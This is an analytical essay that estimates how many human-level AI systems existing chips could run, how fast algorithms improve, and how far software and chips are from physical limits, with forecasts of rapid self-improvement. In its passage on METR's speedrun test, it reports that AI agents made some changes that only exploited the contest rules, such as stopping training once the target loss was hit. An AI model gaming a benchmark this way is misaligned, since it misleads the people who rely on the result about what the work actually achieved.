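| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 32-bit | 24 GB | 1,000 GB/s |
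| GB200 (data centre) | 10^16 FLOP/s | 4-bit | 186 GB | 8,000 GB/s |
| GB300 (data centre) | 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 4-bit | 288 GB | 8,000 GB/s |

The number formats make the gaming card look slower than it is. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and chips process such low-precision numbers much faster than 32-bit ones. Cannell puts the RTX 4090 at up to 10^15 operations a second on matrices in its faster formats. Low precision may be fair in a comparison with the brain, because measurements he cites put a typical synapse at about 5 bits.

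Counting arithmetic alone, the gaming card roughly meets Byrnes's estimate, and one GB200 supplies ten times Carlsmith's central estimate. Memory may be a tighter limit. A program that had to store one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would need 100 terabytes (TB), the memory of about 540 GB200s. Reading all of it once a second would take the bandwidth of about 13 of them.

### How many systems could the world's chips run?

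Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. At full 4-bit speed these 3.4 million chips do about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s each, that would be enough for 42 million human-level systems.

The other way to count starts from how fast the chips can run a real model. Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens all these chips could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available model about as capable as GPT-5, and adjusted the calculation to fit 111 test runs of its near-identical predecessor. Output falls as the input gets longer. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, typical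 of AI agents that write software, they produce 6 billion, and with 128,000 they produce 500 million. One copy writes about 35 tokens a second, about as fast as GPT-5.5, a leading model of April 2026.

| Assumption about each system | Copies on 3.4 million chips |
|---|---|
| Brain at 10^14 FLOP/s (Byrnes) | 420 million |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 42 million |
| Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s (top of Carlsmith's synapse range) | 420,000 |
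| Kimi K2.6 with 8,000 tokens of input | 570 million |
| Kimi K2.6 with 25,000 tokens of input | 170 million |
| Kimi K2.6 with 128,000 tokens of input | 14 million |
| 100 GB of memory that no other copy shares | 8 million |
| 100 TB of memory that no other copy shares | 8,000 |

The typical count for Kimi K2.6 is about four times the central count for the brain. The gap would be much larger if each copy only had to do the arithmetic for writing. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters for each token and does two operations with each parameter, so writing 35 tokens a second takes only about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. This is about 450 times less than the brain's central estimate of 10^15, and would let the chips run 19 billion copies. But a copy working on software also has to process 25 input tokens for every token it writes, which raises the requirement to about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. It must also relate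 each new token to all the earlier ones, and real chips achieve about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. With these included, each copy needs about 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s of chip capacity.

Kimi K2.6 is not a human-level system, however, and stronger models usually cost more to run. GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times as much per token. Epoch AI guesses that about half of that price is profit, whereas Kimi's developer charges roughly what it costs to run, so GPT-5.5 probably takes about four times as much computing. That would cut the typical count to about 45 million copies, almost exactly the figure based on the brain. The match is partly luck, since either number could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A system that had to keep track of weeks of work would be closer to the 128,000-token case, or beyond it. On the other hand, each copy produces 35 tokens a second,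 or about 26 words, which is several times faster than anyone talks, so one copy might do the routine work of several people.

The lowest counts in the table come from limits on memory. Copies of a present-day model can share one set of parameters because the parameters don't change while the copies work. A brain changes its connections as it learns, and Byrnes thinks real AGI will have to learn continuously in the same way. If each copy needed its own 100 GB, the chips could hold 8 million copies, or only 8,000 if each needed 100 TB, however fast the chips did arithmetic. But copies might share most of their parameters and store separately only what each had learned for itself, which would make the number much higher.

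Counting all the world's AI chips makes these numbers about 2.5 times as large, or roughly 100 million systems at the end of 2025 on the central brain estimate. Epoch AI finds that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, which would bring the total to about 350 million by the end of 2026. Earlier estimates are similar. In *Counting AGIs*, cash and Taylor (2024) quote Aschenbrenner's forecast of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents and another of millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects the world to already have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level systems when AGI arrives. No single company owns all these chips, but 1% of them could run about a million systems.

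These figures also show how much further the computing needed to run AI systems could fall. Going by rough figures for GPT-5.5, a leading model already takes up about 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, roughly Carlsmith's estimate for a brain. If the first human-level system needed a similar amount, the brain would not prove that it could run on much less. To expect large savings on that basis, one would have to accept Byrnes's lower estimate or something closer to Yudkowsky's.

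### The cost of learning

The brain provides clearer evidence that AI training wastes computation. A person reaches adult ability within about a billion seconds, or 32 years. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain would perform 10^24 FLOP in that time, including all its learning. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 20 times as much, and GPT-4.5 probably used ten times as much as GPT-4. A hundred thousand GB200s running at full 4-bit speed would do 10^24 FLOP in 17 minutes. Real training uses more precise numbers and runs well below full speed, so a few hours would be more realistic.

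So if a company could make AI learn as efficiently as a brain does, it could produce a human-level system with about 1/200 of the computation used to train GPT-4.5, a reserve of a little over two OOMs. But this figure is as uncertain as the brain estimate. If the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^22 FLOP and the reserve is more than four OOMs, while at 10^17 FLOP/s a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP and the reserve almost disappears.

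Counting only the computing done in one lifetime may also leave out some of what an AI developer would need. The brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and a developer would have to find an equally good starting point for learning. Byrnes thinks this is a modest task, because the brain's design has to fit into the human genome, which is small. The data differ too. Cannell estimates in *Brain Efficiency* that an older person has taken in perhaps 10 billion words, compared with about 100 billion for GPT-3, but people also learn from sight, touch and their own actions. GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person but lacked many ordinary human skills, so its training was not simply equivalent to 20 lifetimes of human learning.

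Byrnes points out that AI models use far more computing for learning, relative to working, than brains do. Raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. One explanation is that a brain of our size would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans died long before then. Byrnes suspects that this is only a small part of the answer and that brains and AI models simply learn in different ways.

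The less efficiently a company trains its first human-level system, the more chips it needs, and the more copies it can run when training ends. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* uses "compute overhang" to mean that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. For example, a company that does 2 × 10^26 FLOP of training in three months must have chips that deliver about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. After training, those chips can run about 25,000 systems at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

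### Finding the algorithm

The brain shows that an efficient algorithm for human-level thought exists, but not that anyone can find it soon. Carlsmith says that creating the software could be "extremely (even prohibitively) difficult" even with a computer that could run it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says that researchers understand little about the cortex, which he regards as the main source of human intelligence. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, but after decades of work and billions of dollars, nobody has turned one into a program with practical uses.

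Byrnes argues that a far better method could exist even though no one has found it, because simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time. He gives wheels on suitcases as an example. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, and the proof may still turn out to be short. These examples make a hidden algorithm believable, but they don't make it likely that researchers will discover it in any given decade. Byrnes guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

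He expects very rapid progress once the new method is discovered. He thinks going from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, whereas he reads the *AI 2027* scenario as requiring millions. He also expects a single consumer GPU to be enough to train and run the system. The chips would already be in place, so nothing physical would slow the change. This prediction depends on his belief that language models will never become superintelligent and that a more brain-like method will replace them. He does not argue for that belief in the post, and language models have continued to improve quickly since he published it in June 2025.

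Cannell draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the brain. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he argues that Yudkowsky's case for an explosive rise depends on the brain being inefficient hardware, and that if the brain is efficient, an AI has little room to improve itself. His evidence is strongest on energy, but Byrnes considers energy almost irrelevant, because electricity for a system that used 1,000 times the brain's power would cost about $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage where Byrnes lives. Even if no one could improve on the brain, AI companies would still gain a good deal from systems that learned as efficiently as it does.

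Byrnes expects language models to help researchers find the new algorithm only in the way that earlier tools did, such as programming libraries and search engines. If automated researchers are much better at the search than he expects, they could find the algorithm well before the end of his 25 years.

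## How much more have better algorithms drawn from the same chips?

The brain may show how little computing a mind needs, but AI researchers have to find ways to use less computing one at a time. They have found many, and in several cases later programs got far more out of old designs or old machines than anyone could when they were new.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues built an early neural network that read handwritten digits. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022 with modern training methods and cut its error rate by 60% without enlarging the network. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and several from elsewhere in computing. In one, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested SAT solvers, programs that check whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many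 problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware, so better programs had helped about as much as better chips over those two decades.

Chess is the most striking example. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimates that the modern program Stockfish would play at the same level on a 100-megahertz desktop computer from 1994. But nobody in 1994 could have written Stockfish. Its developers refined it by playing huge numbers of test games on much faster computers, so old hardware that could run the program might not have been enough to develop it. The post also found that chess engines built on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow machines, which makes chess a less reliable guide to language models, since they are neural networks too.

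These are some of the best cases. Sherry and Thompson studied more than 100 families of algorithms and found that only 30–43% had improved faster than hardware on problems with a million items. Many had hardly improved at all.

OpenAI used about as much computation to train gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, as it used to train GPT-3 in 2020, but the newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates from this comparison that the computation needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

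### Estimating the rate

Researchers use the term "compute multiplier" for a discovery that gets the same result from less computation. The post *Compute Multipliers* estimates that a 5% multiplier would be worth about $5 million to a company with 4,000 GPUs that cost $25,000 each. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts such discoveries among the company's most valuable secrets, so outsiders have to infer the total gain from published models.

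Ho and colleagues did this with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of text more effective at a constant exponential rate, and they fitted both rates to the data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two rates together determine how quickly the need for compute falls. They found that it halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The common figure of about threefold a year comes from this estimate.

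*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* repeats the exercise with benchmark scores, using the capability scale behind the ECI before Epoch AI rescaled it. The model is C = k × log F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with log F, and b is the quality of the software. The researchers estimated k by comparing small and large models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because Meta used the same recipe throughout a generation. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get one year's rise from compute alone, log F would have to increase by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, which means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about six.

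That sixfold figure depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 generation alone implies fourfold progress a year and the Llama 3.1 generation twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measured progress more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He picked a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold in his weighted average, which he rounds to 60. His overall guess for catch-up progress is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

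The individual lines vary widely, from about a twofold fall in compute per year for a score of 50 to nearly 30,000-fold for a score of 45. The line for 45 begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a huge amount of compute, and about a week later Anthropic reached the same score with far less. Algorithms had not improved that much in a week. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that such a spread shows the method is unreliable, and that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Scher reran the analysis without those two models and still got 16-fold for the median and 44-fold for the average, and Shah withdrew the second objection. Shah still expects the method to overstate progress, but he agrees that threefold is too low for catch-up. His own forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13-fold.

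### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap comes from what each study counts. Ho and colleagues measure only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's scores also reflect reasoning training, and his list includes distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. The main estimate in the *Rosetta Stone* paper excludes the distilled models that outsiders can identify.

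Ho and colleagues also assume that every developer has equally good software at any given time. Their estimate is too low if the developers with the most chips also have the best methods, and too high if developers with few chips have them. Epoch AI reports that Parker Whitfill argues correcting for this could cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Epoch AI's post still gives a best guess, including reasoning training, of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

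In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found far smaller gains by experiment than the trend from Ho and colleagues implies, which is about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. They took a small transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. All the tested changes since the LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, cut it 7.9-fold together, though multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7-fold. Including published estimates for changes they didn't test still left the total below 100-fold.

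Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets. At 2023 budgets, the combined gain from all the algorithmic changes is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on.

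| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Leading models, without known distilled models | about 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | about 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| Scher | Cheapest model to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold; overall guess 20-fold (2 to 200) |
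| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extended to 2023 budgets | about 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same changes at 10^16 FLOP | about 1.3-fold |

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas was a few old ideas whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. The measured rate of progress then depends on which design is used as the baseline. They consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same efficient design. These models appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the second comparison shows no progress.

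With a fixed stock of chips, this source of progress would run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with two formulas. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so doubling either one doubles capability. An extreme alternative is that capability equals min(A, T) × T. In that case, if T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also rises.

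The paper also offers a more hopeful reading, in which researchers found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have ever more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would look for other kinds of improvement. The size of the scale effect is also uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond their largest LSTM experiments.

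Better data may explain part of the progress, regardless of scale. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two designs aren't very different, according to Epoch AI's post, which attributes much of the gain to cleaner and better-chosen training text, including text written by other models. A company with a fixed stock of chips could probably keep improving its data, although nobody has measured how much its models would gain.

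### A race on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, comes close to a controlled test of software progress. Every entry uses eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and must reach a loss of 3.28 on text from the same collection of web pages, but entrants may change the model's design, the training method and the code. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up.

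That averages about sixfold a year, but most of the speedup came early. Up to about the 19th record, in January 2025, entrants mainly brought in other people's techniques, and training became about 14 times faster. Over the next 15 months they relied more on original ideas, and training became only another 2.3 times faster, or about twofold a year. METR (2026) estimates that each 1% gain in speed took about eight times as much effort with an original change as with a borrowed one. The later rate is probably the better guide to progress when there are no techniques to borrow from others.

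None of the 33-fold gain came from adding chips, so people can find large savings at a fixed scale when they look for them. This supports the more hopeful reading in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Some of the ideas also work elsewhere. Developers of much larger models have widely adopted Muon, a training method a contestant invented for the speedrun. But the contest's model is tiny and its target never changes, so a trick that saves time there may save nothing in a leading model.

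METR used the speedrun to test how much AI agents could speed up training on their own. It started six AI models from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and gave each one 32 GPUs for experiments, five days, and up to $10,000 for model use and GPU time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that remained when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster.

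For comparison, METR interviewed two leading contestants and concluded that people need about 16 hours of work to gain each 1% of speed, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, the improvement from Opus 4.8 would have cost about $3,750 in human labour. METR also calculates an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures are shaky. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, both horizons would fall below $200. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because GPU time made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, but METR left it out of the human figure because contestants had spent little on it.

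The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's was good enough to accept. He admired GPT-5.5's new way of loading data but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some changes only exploited the rules, for example by stopping training as soon as the loss reached the target.

People had put about 1,650 hours of work, worth around $250,000, into the speedrun, so the agents' contribution was small. The result is already dated. METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. METR also tested agents working alone, and a researcher with an AI assistant might achieve much more than either would separately.

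### GPT-4's abilities on a small computer

When GPT-4 came out, only a data centre could run it. By July 2025, a model that could run on an ordinary laptop could beat it on a broad set of tests. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index that Scher used, and EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, an open model from LG, scores at least 25. EXAONE's 1.2 billion parameters take up about 2.4 GB at 16 bits each, which would also fit in the memory of a recent phone.

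LG trained the model on about 12 trillion tokens. That took about 9 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, over 200 times less than the outside estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Over 28 months, that is a fall of about tenfold a year, the same as Epoch AI's best guess.

The comparison makes the small model look better than it is. The index gives a lot of weight to newer kinds of tests, such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models for in early 2023. Some of the scores for older models are estimates. A model with so few parameters also has little room to store facts, so it probably knows much less than GPT-4 even if it is better at mathematics.

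A comparison between two models from the Chinese company Alibaba is easier to trust. Scher found that Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, despite using about a tenth of the training compute. At 4 bits per parameter, the newer model takes up about 15 GB, so it fits easily on an RTX 4090 gaming card. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on one high-end gaming card were only 6 to 12 months behind the best models anywhere.

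A model that is cheaper to train is not always cheaper to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B costs about as much per token as the model it beat, but it writes many more tokens before it answers, so each answer costs more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites another study by Gundlach and others, which estimates that better algorithms cut the price of reaching a given benchmark score about threefold a year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. That figure is more relevant than Scher's 16- to 60-fold to how many copies a fixed stock of chips could run.

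### From catching up to moving ahead

All these small models came after larger ones that could already do the same things, which made the small ones easier to build. Developers can have a large model write training text for a small one, or train the small one to imitate the large one directly. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a model called BERT while using only 3% as much training compute. Most estimates leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so they count the whole reduction as progress.

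Distillation helps much less at the frontier. Suppose the most capable model in the world took 10^25 FLOP to train. Other companies could use its outputs to match it with far less compute but, as Epoch AI points out, this would not let anyone reach greater capability with the same 10^25 FLOP. Followers also benefit from knowing that the result is possible, and often roughly how the leader achieved it.

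Shah's point about benchmarks also weakens the inference. Developers of later models can train for tests they know they will face, and test questions leak into the training data over time. Part of the fall in compute may therefore reflect better preparation for the tests, which would not help anyone build a system that does something new.

The *Rosetta Stone* paper gives more direct evidence about the frontier. It estimates that if training compute had stayed fixed, better software would still have raised the capability of leading models by about 0.3 units a year, compared with an actual rise of 0.55. On that estimate, a little over half of frontier progress would have continued without more compute. The range is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, and the calculation assumes that software gains are the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

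GPT-5 is probably the best example of software alone improving frontier AI, because it beat GPT-4.5 even though it was probably trained with less compute. But it uses more compute for each answer because it reasons at length, and OpenAI may have trained it partly on the outputs of earlier models.

So catch-up rates of 16-fold or more a year are a poor basis for predicting what a company could do with fixed chips after human-level AGI. A rate of two- to sixfold a year is easier to defend, but even that might not last if scale matters as much as Gundlach and colleagues think. A laptop that runs a GPT-4-level model today could have run one in 2023 if anyone had known how to build it. Whether the same laptop, or even a data centre, could run a superhuman model depends on how much further algorithms can improve, and we can't infer that from the savings made so far.

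## How far are software and chips from their limits?

One way to judge how much further AI could improve is to work out its limits and how far today's systems are from them. Forethought's note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) does this for software, chip technology and the number of chips.

| Source of improvement | Room for improvement | Needs new chips? |
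|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 OOMs | no |
| Better chips of the present type | about 2 OOMs | yes |
| Better chips of any type, up to Landauer's limit | about 6 OOMs, including the 2 above | yes |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 OOMs | yes |
| More chips, using the sun's whole output | about 9 OOMs more | yes |

Forethought roughly estimates that better software and better chips could together raise effective compute by 18 orders of magnitude, 12 of them from software. Only the software gains apply to chips that already exist. Making more chips would bring the total to 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, or 32 with all the sun's energy. The estimates leave out regulation and other human constraints.

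### Matching human learning

Forethought starts by comparing the computation used to train an AI with the computation in a person's lifetime of learning, which is about 10^24 FLOP on the central brain estimate. GPT-6 did not exist when the note came out in March 2025, so Forethought assumed that it would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2, which implied a training run of 10^29 FLOP. If each of those operations were as useful as one in the brain, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. Software could then improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

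OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra without saying how much computation its training took, but press reports allow a rough estimate. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, the family that includes the GB200. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the length of the run at 90 to 120 days, without naming a source. One GB200 does about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and the magazine Asterisk reports that companies achieve 30–75% of a chip's rated speed in training. At 40%, the run comes to:

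100,000 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × (90 to 120 days) = 8 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP

Training with 8-bit numbers could have doubled this. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a similar figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for leading models of 2026, though it does not name Astra.

So the real GPT-6 probably used about a hundredth of the computation that Forethought assumed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. OpenAI seems to have reached that amount one generation late, with GPT-6. In 2025, Epoch AI more modestly predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. At 10^27 FLOP, it used about five times as much.

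The table repeats Forethought's subtraction for smaller training runs and adds the 4 to 10 OOMs that it expects beyond human learning.

| Training compute | Gap to human learning | Total room for software | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP (roughly Astra) | 3 OOMs | 7 to 13 OOMs | 10 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 8 to 14 OOMs | 11 |
| 10^29 FLOP (the GPT-6 that Forethought assumed) | 5 OOMs | 9 to 15 OOMs | 12 |

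In a longer paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden guess 10^28 FLOP for the first system that fully automates AI research. Both this figure and the brain estimate are uncertain, so they widen the gap between them from four OOMs to a range of two to six. Adding the 4 to 10 OOMs beyond human learning gives 6 to 16 OOMs of possible software progress after full automation, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of one OOM a year from chips and software combined.

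Three OOMs is probably too low for a human-level system. Astra still falls short of skilled people at some work, and if present methods would need 10^28 FLOP to match them, the gap is four OOMs. The brain estimate is a larger source of error, because Astra's gap could be anywhere from one to five OOMs across the range from Carlsmith's synapse calculation.

### Going beyond human learning

The brain is unlikely to be the most efficient learner possible. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on it and guess how much each might help.

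| Possible improvement | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| A better balance between size and amount of data | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| Spending all the learning time on relevant material | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better-prepared material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3- to 10-fold |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3- to 30-fold |
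| Better communication between copies | 3- to 10-fold |

The largest number comes from Chinchilla scaling, the rule of about 20 tokens of text per parameter that came from the 2022 discovery about oversized language models. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, but if it takes in one piece of data a second, it gets only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years. By the Chinchilla rule, it is far too large for that much data. A smaller network with much more data could be trained to perform equally well with about 30,000 times less computation, or 4.5 OOMs.

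Davidson and Houlden call this a naive extrapolation, and the brain may well follow a different rule. One piece of data a second also seems low, given how much the eyes take in. If the true number were a thousand times higher, the brain would be much closer to the recommended balance, but still far too large.

AI could avoid several limits on how people learn. A machine-learning expert spends at most eight hours a day learning things relevant to the job, and often much less. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and each synapse adjusts only to nearby activity, whereas AI training adjusts every parameter according to the error in the final answer. The human genome holds at most about a billion bits, which limits how complicated the brain's learning algorithm can be. AI researchers could write a much longer algorithm.

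Multiplying all the low guesses gives about four OOMs, and multiplying all the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the top of the range to ten OOMs because 14 seems extremely high to them and they may have counted some gains twice. They did not base this 10,000-fold cut on a calculation.

Davidson and Houlden mean these OOMs as gains in ability from a fixed amount of training compute. On their view, after ten OOMs of progress, a company might use 10^27 FLOP to train a system that would take 10^37 FLOP with today's methods. They don't expect a company to be able to repeat Astra's training with anything like 10^17 FLOP, which a single GB200 running at full 4-bit speed could do in ten seconds, and they say that no program will ever make a basic calculator think like a top expert.

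With existing chips, AI may not reach even the brain's efficiency. Evolution developed the brain's algorithm and hardware together, but a company that could not replace its chips would have to fit new algorithms to hardware designed for older ones. Davidson and Houlden mention memory access as one possible constraint, and it was also Cannell's main objection to running a brain on a GPU.

### Landauer's limit

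Forethought measures chip technology by the number of operations that a chip can do with one joule of energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for roughly 3 × 10^20 erasures.

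To convert erasures into FLOP, Forethought considers an operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one. Sixteen bits go in and eight come out, so the chip erases at least eight. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds to ten erasures per FLOP, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. It estimates that today's chips achieve about 10^13, which leaves 6.5 OOMs of possible improvement.

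The figure for today's chips is somewhat high. Infobae reports that a rack of 72 GB200s draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the other equipment. A GB200 does 10^16 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, and its speed roughly halves each time the number of bits doubles.

| Hardware or limit | Number format | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Nvidia's leading chip of 2023) | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 |
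| GB200, with its share of the rack | 16-bit | 1.3 × 10^12 |
| GB200, with its share of the rack | 8-bit | 2.6 × 10^12 |
| GB200, with its share of the rack | 4-bit | 5 × 10^12 |
| Forethought's figure for today | not stated | 10^13 |
| Human brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts | none | 5 × 10^13 |
| Estimated limit of present chip technology | 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 |
| Estimated limit of present chip technology | 4-bit | 5 × 10^15 |
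| Landauer's limit, at ten erasures per operation | 8-bit | 3 × 10^19 |

Landauer's limit in the table assumes 8-bit numbers, so it should be compared with the GB200's 8-bit efficiency. That leaves room for about seven OOMs of improvement instead of 6.5. The assumption of ten erasures per operation matters much more, because an ordinary circuit multiplies two numbers in many small steps and discards intermediate results along the way. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* allows a million erasures per operation on a games console, which would lower the limit to about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. The GB200's 8-bit efficiency could then improve only about 100-fold. The console probably used longer numbers, which take more erasures, so a million is too many for an 8-bit operation. But ten may be achievable only with circuits that avoid most of the erasures in today's designs.

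### The limit of present chip technology

Nearly all processors today use a type of transistor circuit called CMOS. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips could become. In their model, each operation uses energy in two ways, by switching transistors and by charging the wires that carry data between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance of the charged wires × voltage²)

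With values from the middle of the researchers' ranges, an operation on 4-bit numbers takes 300 switches, each using about 1.7 × 10^-19 joules, and charging the wires takes about as much energy again. The total is about 10^-16 joules, which would allow 10^16 FLOP per joule. But the best achievable values are uncertain, and some of the ranges span a factor of 100. The researchers therefore drew values at random many times and got a central estimate of 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule.

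They assumed that the energy needed grows with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule for 16-bit numbers, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. They see a 50% chance that progress stops before that point, and they estimate that efficiency can still improve 50- to 1,000-fold. Forethought's figure of two orders of magnitude comes from this estimate.

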